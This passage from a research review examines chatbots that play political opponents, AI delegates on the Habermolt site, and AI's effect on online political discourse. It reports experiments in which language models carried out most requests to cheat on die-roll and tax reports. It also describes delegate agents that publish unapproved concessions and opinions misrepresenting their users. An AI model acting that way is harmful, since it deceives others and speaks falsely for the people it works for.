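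### Warmth after ten minutes and after a week

The third study, with 679 Democrats, added two comparison groups, one that argued with a bot about cats and dogs and one that played Space Invaders. The other participants spent ten minutes posing as policy researchers and questioning a bot that played a Republican. They then rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees, compared with 17.0 after the pet argument and 17.1 after the game (*d* = 0.58 and 0.59). Chatting with a polite AI made no difference by itself. Even the group that questioned the Republican bot still felt cold towards Republicans.

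The fall from 0.46 right after the chat to 0.05 a week later comes from the fifth study, in which 1,104 Democrats talked with a bot for five minutes. On the thermometer, the Republican bot's advantage over the pet bot shrank from 9.75 points to about one, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

The pooled figure of 0.12, which includes a one-week follow-up of the third study, is probably too high. It isn't adjusted for how warm people felt before the chat, because the third study didn't measure that. In the fifth study, adjusting for earlier warmth cut the one-week effect from 0.11 to 0.05, so perhaps half of the 0.11 difference existed before anyone talked to a bot. But so many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero that averages may miss small changes. An analysis of participants' rankings suggested that about a fifth of the immediate effect persisted.

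The remaining warmth seemed to be concentrated among the more extreme half of partisans, where the pooled effect was 0.26. The fifth study's planned test for such a difference was not significant, so a new experiment is needed to test the pattern.

The bots' immediate effects may look somewhat larger than they were because the team excluded people who switched browser tabs more than twice during the activity. Some people may have switched tabs because they disliked what they were reading, and the estimates would be too high if the rule mainly removed Democrats irritated by the Republican bot. Fewer people remained in the analysis after talking to that bot than after the other activities: 198 against 244 and 237 in the third study, and 524 against 580 in the fifth. However, chance could have produced either gap, and the groups that remained had similar ages and political views.

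Lira Luttges and colleagues hope that repeated conversations with a bot can make up for the fading. Booster doses of other treatments did not noticeably help in Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood's work, and nobody in these five studies talked to an opposing bot more than once.

### Information or feeling

Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that contact with bots works more through knowledge than through lower anxiety and greater empathy, whereas Pettigrew and Tropp's analysis found the reverse for human contact. If Luttges and colleagues are right, talking with a chatbot differs in kind from talking with a person, and might be good for correcting false beliefs but poor at making people comfortable with one another.

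The paper's main evidence is a text analysis that was not planned in advance. GPT-5.4-mini scored all 4,012 bot conversations from 1 to 5 on how much the bot contradicted stereotypes of the group it represented, how specific it was, how much empathy it expressed and how friendly it was. The opposing bots scored 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes and the pet bots 1.33. The differences in friendliness (0.35) and empathy (0.25) were much smaller.

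The design of this comparison almost guaranteed its result. A bot that argues about cats has no chance to contradict a stereotype about Republicans, and the scoring rules gave the lowest mark to any bot that represented no social group. The researchers also gave both kinds of bot the same politeness norms. The scores show how the bots differed, but not which difference made people warmer.

The third study offers better support. Its scoring model rated the pet bot as slightly more empathetic than the Republican bot and about as friendly, but only the Republican bot made Democrats warmer, so the bot's pleasant manner can't be the whole explanation. But the anxiety and empathy that matter in Pettigrew and Tropp's account are those of the person having the contact, and the team measured neither.

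In the second study, Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer toward the other party (a correlation of 0.22). Republicans also warmed (*d* = 0.29), but their warming was not linked to more accurate beliefs (−0.01), so something besides corrected beliefs must have made them warmer. The researchers also tested the full sequence, in which surprising content improves beliefs and better beliefs increase warmth. With the stereotype scores, the result for Democrats could not be distinguished from zero. With a measure of how closely the bot's messages matched the six statements, it was significant but tiny. Participants who found the bot informative warmed more. Finding it empathetic was more weakly linked to warming, but the difference between the two links could be due to chance.

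Lira Luttges and colleagues contrast their results with those of Santoro and Broockman, whose human pairs grew no warmer when they talked politics. They suggest that people can take in a bot's political points because a bot isn't judging them. Emotion still matters in this explanation, because lower anxiety is what lets people take in the information. The tasks also differed. Santoro and Broockman's pairs praised their own party or criticised the other, whereas the people talking to the bot were told to find out what the other side thinks. People might also warm to a human opponent if their task was to interview that person.

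In a preliminary study, *Computers Are Soci(Et)Al Actors* (Voronin, 2026), people who encountered AI agents whose profiles signalled a transgender identity reported less intergroup anxiety and more empathy towards transgender people than those whose agents gave no such signal. At least some AI stand-ins can therefore affect the feelings that matter in human contact.

### The same arguments in a different manner

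Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ran a direct test in two experiments with 1,035 Americans, keeping a bot's task constant and varying how it treated people. Participants gave their views on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and GPT-4o-mini then argued against each participant's most extreme view. The bot presented the other side's case, but it was not quite a stand-in because its messages were labeled "AI" and it did not play a person.

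One version of the bot was blunt. A second was receptive, meaning it hedged, acknowledged the participant's points and avoided flat contradiction. A third was receptive and added active listening, mainly by ending each message with questions. A comparison group had a pleasant chat about firefighters. Before and after the chat, all participants also rated how warmly they felt towards a person who disagreed with them on the issue.

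Compared with the firefighter chat, the bots' arguments made participants' views less extreme by about the same amount whether the bot was blunt (*d* = 0.28) or listened (*d* = 0.27). But the listening bot increased warmth towards opponents by 0.23 over the firefighter chat and by 0.55 over the blunt bot, which implies that the blunt bot left people colder than the firefighter chat did. The receptive version without active listening, which only the first experiment included, did no better than the firefighter chat.

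So when the arguments stay the same, manner determines whether people like their opponents better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots work mainly through information, unless one separates information about a policy from information about the people who support it. Hruschka and Appel's bot gave reasons for a policy, while the Republican bot gave Democrats a more favorable picture of Republicans than they had expected. The tone in which someone argues for gun rights might show whether gun owners are reasonable people, even though the quality of the argument doesn't. On that reading, a friendly manner is itself information about opponents, and the effects of manner and information are difficult to separate in any conversation.

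Lira Luttges and colleagues' later bots also mixed the two. For the fourth and fifth studies, the team rewrote the instructions so that the bot had to admit where its own side was wrong, grant what was reasonable in the other view, emphasise shared values and be warm and "self-deprecating when appropriate". These instructions describe an unusually agreeable opponent. Only the second and third studies tested the original idea of a bot that plays a typical partisan.

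### Opponents who agree

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* separates someone's side from their opinion, since people usually infer both from a party label. Each of 1,983 Americans chose an issue and described a position on it. A GPT-4.1 bot then posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges. The researchers compared the results with those from the most ordinary kind of political talk, in which a fellow partisan agrees.

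The most effective bot played a supporter of the opposing party who agreed with the participant. It raised warmth towards that party by 4.3 points and reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, or 11 per cent of the starting level. A bot playing a fellow partisan who disagreed also lowered polarization, by 3.1 points, but mainly because participants cooled towards their own party. Polarization was measured as the difference in warmth towards the two parties, so it could fall without participants thinking better of the other side. When the bot played an opponent who disagreed, warmth towards the other party rose by 2.3 points, but the gain disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly recognised the bot's position.

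This supports the view that contact works when it upsets an expectation. Participants who met an opponent that agreed with them came to see the two parties as 19 per cent less far apart on the issue, but the researchers had randomly assigned the bot to agree. Lira Luttges and colleagues checked beliefs against what real partisans said, whereas in this experiment the new belief could be true or false. The danger is that a company or campaign could use the same method to create a flattering picture of a party.

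The bot also did not change participants' own positions. When more than 1,600 people answered again at least four weeks later, the effects had gone, except that those who had met a fellow partisan who disagreed with them still thought their own party was further from their view. The researchers regard the bot as a tool for studying conversation and do not propose it as a replacement for talking to people.

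### When a bot does no better than an essay or a document

Other experiments were a harder test of chatbots because their comparison groups also thought about the other side. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026), Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting. Most argued with an AI, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Within each group, some people defended their own opinion and others argued for the one they opposed.

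Overall, the AI conversations did not reduce affective polarization more than the essays. The AI seemed to help people who defended their own view (*d* = 0.33), but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). It made almost no difference for devil's advocates (*d* = 0.08). The reason may be that the bot always argues against the position the participant takes. If Cole defends gun rights, it makes Dana's case, but if he has to argue for background checks, it tells him why his own side is right. Devil's advocates who argued with the AI also reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than those who wrote essays (*d* = 0.53). Among people defending their own view, the AI improved that understanding (*d* = 0.74) but reduced support for democratic norms relative to the essay (*d* = 0.35).

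With only 58 essay writers across two tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. If the writers were evenly divided, an advantage for the AI would have needed to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant.

Hata and colleagues used an even closer comparison. Seventeen Japanese students, in groups of two or three, planned how to prevent friction between Japanese and Chinese residents of an imaginary dormitory. Nine of them consulted GroupEnvoy, the chatbot that represents three Chinese students. The other eight read a document with the Chinese students' self-introductions and plans, and a summary of their discussion.

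Seven of the eight attitudes measured improved significantly over the session, but none improved significantly more with the chatbot than with the document. The chatbot's largest apparent advantage was in reducing intergroup anxiety, which fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among its users and by 0.34 among those who read the document. But the chatbot users began more anxious (5.30 against 4.40), and the two groups finished almost level (4.13 and 4.06). As in the Afghan trial, scores drifting back towards the average could explain much of the difference. With only seventeen participants, the study was too small to settle the question.

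The interviews are more informative. Participants liked that the chatbot had no feelings to hurt, and some asked it questions they would have thought intrusive to ask a person. Three of the nine chatbot users stopped trying to imagine the Chinese students' perspective and left the program to represent it. One explained that the chatbot "would handle that for me". Several found it hard to see individuals behind a program that summarised a group, whereas most of those who read the document could picture the students as real people with different lives. Only two of the 17 participants, one chatbot user and one document reader, thought better of Chinese people in general.

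Real members of the group could check what GroupEnvoy said in their name, a safeguard the partisan bots lacked. Two of the three Chinese students reviewed its 30 replies, and one judged 29 faithful to their views and the other 28. The errors included attributing one student's life story to another.

### Why the results differ

How much a chatbot helps depends heavily on what it is compared with. The table gives the main comparisons, with effects on feelings towards the other side immediately after the conversation.

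| Study | The bot's part | The comparison | Advantage of the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, third study | Answered questions as a Republican | Chat about pets, or a game | 0.58 and 0.59 SD |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, fifth study | The same, with instructions to be warm and fair | Chat about pets | 0.46 SD |
| Hruschka and Appel | Argued for the other side and listened | Chat about firefighters | 0.23 SD |
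| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | Agreed, as a member of the other party | A bot from one's own party that agreed | 4.3 degrees |
| Zhu and colleagues | Argued for the other side | Essay defending one's own view | 0.33 SD (uncertain) |
| Hata and colleagues | Spoke for three Chinese students | Document with the same content | No clear difference |

Chatbots do best when compared with activities that contain nothing about the other side, and their advantage is least certain when the comparison group also had to think about the issue or read what opponents had said. This pattern is consistent with stand-ins working mainly by giving information, which a document can also do. Lira Luttges and colleagues did not include a group who read a short, accurate article about Republicans' environmental views, so their study can't show whether questioning the bot warmed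 people more than reading would have.

The studies also differ in how much participants had to learn. Democrats who thought that Republicans opposed green consumption were badly mistaken, and the correct information was reassuring. Accurate information is less likely to reassure people on issues where the parties really are far apart. The participants' task matters too, since people asked to find out what Republicans think are more likely to be curious, while people asked to argue are more likely to defend themselves. This difference in tasks may explain some of the gap between the largest effects in the table and those Hruschka and Appel found.

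None of the experiments in this section compared warmth after talking to a bot with warmth after talking to a human opponent. Hruschka and Appel mention this as a limitation. The first study by Lira Luttges and colleagues came closest, because some participants talked to a live opponent and others to a bot. But the researchers analysed only how willing participants had been to talk.

An indirect comparison favours human partners over chatbots. In Rossiter and Carlson's experiment, chatting by text with a human opponent still reduced animosity by 0.36 three days later, relative to writing alone. The chatbot figures after one week are between 0.05 and 0.15. But the studies differ in topic, comparison group and delay, and the four extra days could matter a lot when effects fade this fast.

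Studies with more lifelike bots may not settle the question either. *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact* (Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to have 70 white students talk once a day for three days to an animated figure on their phones, presented as either a Black student from Nigeria or a white student from another city in the participant's own country. The plan's strengths are its repeated meetings and a follow-up after a week. But it includes neither a human partner nor a group without any contact, and the researchers call for later studies that compare such figures with people. They also intended to exclude participants who did not feel that the conversation met Allport's conditions, which would leave out those for whom the artificial contact did not feel like contact.

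### Towards real conversations or away from them

A chatbot that adds little lasting warmth could still be worthwhile if it led people to talk to real opponents. The fourth study by Lira Luttges and colleagues is the best test of this so far, because its 1,069 participants had to follow through on their choice. After five minutes with an opposing bot, 67 per cent chose a real conversation with a member of the other party over writing about death, compared with 61 per cent after the pet bot.

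The true difference is plausibly between about 1 and 12 percentage points. The increase was clearer among Republicans than among Democrats, for whom it could be due to chance, but the two parties' increases did not differ reliably from each other.

The cause is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers had instructed the pet bot to debate and look for weak points in what people said, and five minutes of that may have put some participants off further conversation. Without a group that had no chat, it is impossible to tell how much the opposing bot encouraged people and how much the pet bot discouraged them. Second, the opposing bot was the warm, self-critical version, so participants who chose the conversation may have expected a similar person. The researchers do not report how these conversations went, and a disappointing one could make people less willing the next time.

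Evidence from the other experiments is mixed. Hruschka and Appel found that people who had argued with the listening bot were more willing to talk to a human opponent than those who had argued with the blunt one (*d* = 0.29). The difference was much larger for willingness to talk to the same bot again (*d* = 1.35). They did not compare either result with the firefighter chat. People also answered the receptive bots more receptively, but when Hruschka and Appel asked them to reply to another participant on a new topic, they wrote no more receptively than anyone else.

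In Hata and colleagues' questionnaires, chatbot users and document readers reported almost the same increase in their intention to meet Chinese students. In the interviews, chatbot users mostly said they would be less reluctant to meet them, while document readers were more likely to say they now wanted to. A chatbot that lowers anxiety may make people willing to accept an invitation to meet without making them seek one.

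On balance, this evidence suggests that a short chat with an AI stand-in makes people slightly more likely to talk to a real opponent if someone offers them the chance immediately. There is no sign that one such chat discourages human contact, but the evidence does not show how many people would stop meeting opponents if the AI were always available.

The first study's results suggest who they might be. The people who most dreaded a human opponent would probably have avoided one anyway, so a bot replaces little human contact for them. The typical participant disliked the two conversations almost equally and might have talked to a person if it was easy. For that larger group, convenience would matter more than fear, and a bot is easier to reach than a stranger from the other party. An app could reduce this risk by ending each chat with the offer of a real partner, as the fourth study did.

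## AI agents that speak for people, and who answers for what they say

An AI delegate speaks in the name of a real person, who may be offline at the time, and other people may hold that person to what it writes. This doesn't happen when a chatbot plays a typical supporter of gun control, because it speaks for no one in particular. The fullest public example of AI delegates is Habermolt, a website that Low and colleagues built for them. By May 2026, 159 agents had posted 2,404 opinions there in 140 debates.

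### How a Habermolt agent represents its user

The agent conducts informal interviews, with instructions to be a good conversationalist and ask one question at a time. It uses the same file of the user's views in every debate. Users can read and edit the file, but they can't trace how a particular line affects what the agent writes.

Users set how often their agent joins new debates, and each opinion it writes is two to four sentences long. The instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second. They ban "however", "on the other hand" and other hedges. An agent whose file gives no clear signal is supposed to say it has no clear position. These rules should prevent bland, balanced summaries, but they could also leave out a user's doubts.

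Any agent can then read all the opinions and propose a statement of common ground, and every agent ranks the proposals. The site picks the winner by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. Because debates have no rounds, new proposals keep arriving after agents have voted. The site places each new proposal in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. If Dana's agent has ranked four proposals, a fifth goes third in her ranking, although neither she nor her agent has read it.

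Low and colleagues compared the winning statements from ten Habermolt debates with statements from nine other methods. Two language models judged which statement better represented each user, based on the user's file and the agent's opinion. Among consistent verdicts, one judge chose Habermolt's winner over a statement written by a single model in one attempt 62 per cent of the time, and the other did so 93 per cent of the time. But the winners were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily a government could act on them. No user took part in the judging, so the test can't show whether people would recognise the statements as their own.

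### Mistakes that users rarely correct

Opinions that agents wrote from the file alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete one may hold more unusual views. Still, the model's own ideas seem to fill the gaps in what it knows about a user. Someone who reads such opinions to find out what the other side thinks may learn a good deal about the model instead.

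When users did complain, they often wanted a weaker claim. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that AI-written paragraphs made writers seem more extreme. The ban on hedges may contribute to these stronger claims. Other users wanted the agent to mention a second consideration or to write more simply ("I don't even know what this is saying"). Another objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

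Of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had posted an opinion, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some may have missed mistakes, because each user's weekly email covers only the action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Correcting the file changes only what the agent writes from then on. Users have to find and fix the same mistake in each earlier debate themselves, which takes longer the more active the agent has been.

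When an AI rewords someone's message, that person can reject the new wording before it is sent. Dana reads her assistant's suggestion before Cole does, and the writers in the gun-policy experiment rejected about a third of GPT-3's suggestions. This is a weak safeguard, since people often accept AI text unedited. On Habermolt, people can object only after their agent has published an opinion for them, when other agents may already have drafted statements that take the mistaken opinion into account.

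### Who gets the blame when a conversation fails

Researchers studied blame in AI-assisted conversation before agents could post on their own. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had 113 students chat by phone with a stranger who secretly worked for the researchers. Some used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, which offered smart replies. After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get places in a lifeboat. The accomplice followed a script and either agreed pleasantly or refused to cooperate. The students then divided responsibility for the outcome into shares totalling 100 per cent.

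After failed conversations on WhatsApp, students gave their partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility and themselves the rest. After failed conversations on Allo, where they could also assign responsibility to the AI, they gave their partner 64 per cent, themselves 20 per cent and the AI 16 per cent. They gave the AI almost no credit when conversations succeeded. Students also trusted their partner more on Allo than on WhatsApp, whether the conversation succeeded or failed.

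The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Madeleine Elish had earlier used "moral crumple zone" for people, such as pilots, who take the blame when automated systems fail. Here the AI was given some of the blame for a person's behavior. It deserved none, because the accomplice never used a smart reply, so the AI had written none of the messages that wrecked the conversation.

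The experiment's two groups used different apps, and only the Allo group had a third party to blame, which may have prompted them to blame it. But that would not explain why they assigned less responsibility to their partners and no less to themselves, or why they trusted their partners more. The sample was also small, with only 24 students left in each of the two failed-conversation groups after exclusions.

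This fits the finding in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* that AI labels make a message weaker evidence of the sender's character. In one of its experiments, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to send a message. The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two. A score above 0.5 suggests a warm sender, a score below 0.5 suggests a cold one, and 0.5 means the message is not evidence either way. An apology scored 0.75 without an AI label and 0.50 with one. A message that blamed the reader rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, though that change could be due to chance.

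However, people can be responsible for harm that reveals little about their character. Someone whose dog bites a passer-by may bear the passer-by no ill will and still have to pay the medical bill. Likewise, an insult from someone's AI agent might be her responsibility even if it reveals little about her feelings.

### Honesty when a machine does the reporting

People who delegate may also use the machine to avoid responsibility. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

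| How people reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. The dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and a cautious middle setting counted as partial cheating. But the pattern held when the researchers looked at the size of the false reports instead. People seem to cheat more when they can ask for a result without spelling out the lie.

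In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as most people now do with AI. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from a machine than from a human agent. Across this experiment and a similar one about declaring taxable income, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for outright cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are well behind today's, and explicitly banning cheating at the end of the instructions sharply reduced their compliance.

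The risk that a political agent will make false claims depends on what its user asks for. An agent told to win people over may use a false statistic even if the campaigner never asked for one. Habermolt's agents have the less risky task of reporting what their users think.

Delegating decisions to AI does not always make people treat each other worse. In the experiment reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could secretly let a language model make decisions that affected another person, and did so about 41 per cent of the time. The decisions of people who didn't know whether they faced a person or a model scored about the same on an index of payoffs (0.71) as those of people who knew they faced a person (0.69). Participants were also about as generous when someone had chosen to hand a decision to the model as when the model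 had been assigned the decision at random.

### Apologies that a machine wrote

If an agent offends someone, its user may not be able to repair much of the damage by having the same agent apologise. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (Lim, Hong and Schneider, 2025) reports an experiment in which 464 people read an apology from an organisation in a crisis. Some were told that a person had written it and others that AI had. Readers thought the apology less sincere and felt more negative emotion when they were told AI had written it. Zhu and Molnar describe a similar experiment with a fictitious company that had suffered a data breach. Readers who learned that ChatGPT had helped with its apology were less willing to forgive the company.

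Using AI may harm a personal apology more than a corporate one, because nobody expects a company's statement to be heartfelt. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five studies with 3,649 British people. According to the University of Kent, using AI for tasks such as writing wedding vows and personal messages drew much more criticism than using it to write code or organise a schedule. Everett explains that using AI "makes people think you care less about the task".

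None of these experiments on blame, honesty or apologies used political opponents; they involved students, strangers playing for small sums, imagined friends and organisations. Habermolt's debates cover political questions, but Low and colleagues did not sort users into opposing sides or measure what they thought of one another. Partisans may be much less willing than the students to blame a program for an opponent's words.

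### An unread concession and an unread insult

Suppose Dana has an agent on a site like Habermolt, and Cole reads its posts. She has told it that she wants background checks on every gun sale, including private ones. It writes in her name, "I could accept checks at shops alone." A week later, in another debate, it writes, "People who oppose checks care more about a hobby than about children." Dana has read neither post, and a filter for abusive words would probably let the insult through because it contains no slur.

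The law on human agents helps in judging the concession, though a website debate rarely creates a contract. Broadly, an agent's agreement binds the person it acts for if she authorised it, or if her own conduct gave the other side good reason to think she had. Dana authorised her agent to state her views, not to make concessions. If the site tells readers that agents post unattended, Cole should ask her to confirm the concession before he relies on it. He can't fairly accuse her of breaking her word. But if he has publicly conceded something in return, she owes him a prompt correction, because she chose to let an unattended agent speak to him.

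People may find it easier to make concessions through an AI, and easier to disown them. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 12 students used an AI go-between in a role-played disagreement over how to spend a project's resources. One student thought people would be "more willing to concede" if the request came from the AI. The students also raised concerns about who would be accountable for decisions the AI had influenced.

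The insult could have come from something Dana said in an interview, from the agent's exaggeration of a milder remark, or from the model alone. Cole can't tell which, so the post is weaker evidence that she despises him than an insult she had typed or approved would be. She is still responsible for running an agent she doesn't check, and for how she responds when Cole shows her the post. The site's operator shares the responsibility, since it wrote the agent's instructions and chose to publish posts before users had seen them.

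Dana has not corrected the posts, but that gives Cole little reason to think they are accurate, because few users ever correct their agents. On Habermolt, only about 9 per cent do. Suppose that 20 of every 100 opinions misstate the user's view. If every user checked, all 20 would be corrected and Cole could trust the rest. If only 9 per cent of users make corrections, and they catch every mistake, about 18 of the 20 remain. An uncorrected opinion is then accurate 80 ÷ 98 = 82 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for opinions overall.

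A label that says "written by AI" does not solve this problem either, as a recent Arizona ruling suggests. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) summarises the case. Before a judge sentenced a man for manslaughter, the victim's family played a video in which an AI version of the victim expressed forgiveness in words his sister had imagined. The judge praised the video, treated the forgiveness as the victim's own and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years. On 30 September 2026, an appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. It accepted the genuine footage in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented the sister's words as the victim's. Everyone knew that AI had made the video, but the court held that this did not correct the false attribution.

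The ruling concerns a criminal sentence and a man who could neither approve nor object to the words, so it sets no rule for political debate. The distinction still applies to Dana. Cole can tell whose words he is reading if they are labeled "Dana's agent, not reviewed by Dana", but he has to guess if he sees only her name and an AI label.

A record of the original and altered text would settle more. For a reworded message, it would include what Dana typed, what the assistant suggested and what she sent. A delegate's post may have no original, so the record would have to include the interview, the file from that night, the agent's instructions and whether Dana had opened the post. It could show that she had asked for checks on private sales and that the agent had invented the concession. It could also show that she had called gun owners selfish in an interview, in which case Cole would be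 right to take the insult personally.

If Cole could always read Dana's first drafts in such a record, he would see the insults that rewording was meant to spare him, and she might stop speaking frankly to her agent. A sealed record that a neutral person opens only in a dispute would avoid most of these problems. Neither an open nor a sealed record would work well with Habermolt's current files, which don't link a post to the remarks behind it. Low and colleagues want to divide the files into separate entries that users can trace to each post.

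### Rules for speaking on someone's behalf

The broader objection to delegates is that they remove commitment from politics. When Dana tells Cole what she thinks, she risks embarrassment, may have to defend her view, and can't easily say the opposite next week. This is partly why people take her words seriously. An agent risks nothing when it posts while she sleeps, and she risks nothing either if she can always blame it.

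People have long let others speak for them. Members of parliament vote on behalf of constituents who have never heard of the bill, lawyers negotiate for clients, and interpreters speak in the first person for people whose language the listener doesn't know. These arrangements preserve commitment because rules set out what the go-between may do and who is responsible for a mistake. The rules vary by country and profession, but the main ones are easy to compare with Habermolt.

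| Usual rule for people who speak for others | Habermolt's agents |
|---|---|
| A lawyer needs the client's consent to settle a case | State positions and rank compromises without asking |
| A court interpreter conveys everything the speaker says, including insults and hesitation, and adds nothing | Compose opinions from a file, under instructions that ban hedges |
| A lawyer generally can't act for both sides in a dispute | Site-hosted agents run on the same model, whichever side their users take |
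| A lawyer who deceives a court or ignores the client's instructions may lose the right to practise | Users can correct or withdraw a post, but Low and colleagues describe no penalty for anyone |
| Voters can remove a representative at the next election | Users can change what the agent says at any time |

Delegates do better on the last point, since voters can't rewrite a politician's speech. They do worst on consent, which matters most for Dana's concession. A site could require her approval before an agent concedes anything or comments on other people, and let it post routine opinions without asking. This would reduce the scale that makes delegates attractive, but far less than asking her to read everything.

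Someone also has to be able to check an AI's work. Farooq and colleagues found that teachers gave AI a task when they could check the result against a correct answer in a textbook or marking guide. Nine of 13 accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but 11 did not use AI to encourage students or support them emotionally. Only Dana knows what her opinion is, so neither the site nor a professional body can check an AI's version of it without her.

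Human go-betweens have faults too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people chose someone to decide how much money to give away on their behalf. They tended to pick the agents who gave least, and donations fell. Similarly, a person can hire a ruthless lawyer, but the lawyer may refuse to lie. In the die-roll experiments, many human agents refused to lie, while the language models usually obeyed.

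An agent that behaves better than its user could cause harm more slowly. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others for them. In the model, cooperative agents can raise cooperation at first but then make people who prefer to cooperate rarer, which reduces demand for such agents. No data yet support this theoretical possibility.

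Rules can make Dana answer for her agent's words, but they can't give her and Cole the benefits of talking to each other. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is meant to change the people who take part, and that on Habermolt most of it happens between agents. A user might still change her mind after reading the winning statement, though the site has no way yet to measure whether that happens. Two well-regulated agents could reach a fair agreement while the people they represent go on hating each other, as can happen when lawyers settle a dispute for their clients.

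## Records and surveys of AI in real political communication

Few people have an agent like Dana's that debates in their name. Many more write their own political posts, some with a chatbot's help. Researchers can collect millions of these posts, but they can rarely tell which ones AI helped write or how readers on the other side reacted to them. The data from real use therefore provide little evidence about contact between opposing groups.

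### An American forum before and after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the subject. The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from September 2021 to February 2022 and from the same months a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, halfway through the second period. To estimate its effect, the researchers subtracted the change in comments after 30 November 2021 from the change after ChatGPT's release. This method assumes that, without ChatGPT, comments would have changed in the same way in both winters.

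They scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by counting phrases that one party's members of Congress had used more than the other's in 2021. "Gun violence" moves the score toward liberal, and "illegal immigrants" moves it toward conservative. They classified commenters as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by the average slant of their comments from June to November 2021. They used one program to predict what share of readers would call each comment toxic, and another to measure hostility by how close the comment's words were in meaning to "hate".

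By this method, ChatGPT's release made liberal-leaning authors' comments 0.0030 more liberal and conservative-leaning authors' comments 0.0026 more conservative. Hostility fell by about 0.004 and toxicity by about 0.002 in both groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models polarize opinions but moderate emotions.

The researchers propose that an AI assistant tends to agree with the message it is answering, because developers train models partly on people's ratings and people like agreement. Cole would therefore sound more firmly in favour of gun rights when using one to answer a fellow gun owner, and would concede something when using it to answer Dana. In the Reddit data, replies that the researchers classed as AI-assisted moved further towards the slant of the post they answered than other replies did. This shift was stronger between allies, and people online mostly talk to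 allies, so the net result would be more polarization.

The calming effect did not depend on who was talking. Among conservatives, hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. Hostility also fell in comments classed as human-written. The researchers suggest that people had begun to copy the politer tone around them.

If the mechanism is real, it limits how far the laboratory results generalize. Huq and colleagues' relational assistant reduced segregation by opinion in small groups that the researchers had deliberately mixed. On a forum where most replies go to allies, acknowledging the other person in the same way could entrench each side.

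### What changed in the ChatGPT winter

The table gives the change after 30 November in each winter, calculated from the paper's regression results. ChatGPT was available only in the second winter.

| Measure and group | Change, winter 2021–22 | Change, winter 2022–23 | Difference (the reported effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Slant, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
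| Hostility, liberal-leaning authors | −0.0002 | −0.0041 | −0.0039 |
| Hostility, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0002 | −0.0045 | −0.0043 |
| Toxicity, liberal-leaning authors | −0.0005 | −0.0027 | −0.0022 |
| Toxicity, conservative-leaning authors | +0.0003 | −0.0014 | −0.0017 |

Slant hardly changed in the winter when ChatGPT arrived. Almost all of the reported polarization comes from the winter before, when both groups drifted towards the centre, probably because of how the researchers sorted commenters. Suppose a woman with no strong leaning wrote four comments in the autumn of 2021 and one of them happened to mention gun violence. She counts as liberal-leaning. In December she writes about other things and her average returns to zero, an effect known as regression to the mean. By the autumn of 2022 her average has settled, so there is no similar shift that winter. Subtracting one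 winter's change from the other's makes it look as if ChatGPT had pushed her to the left.

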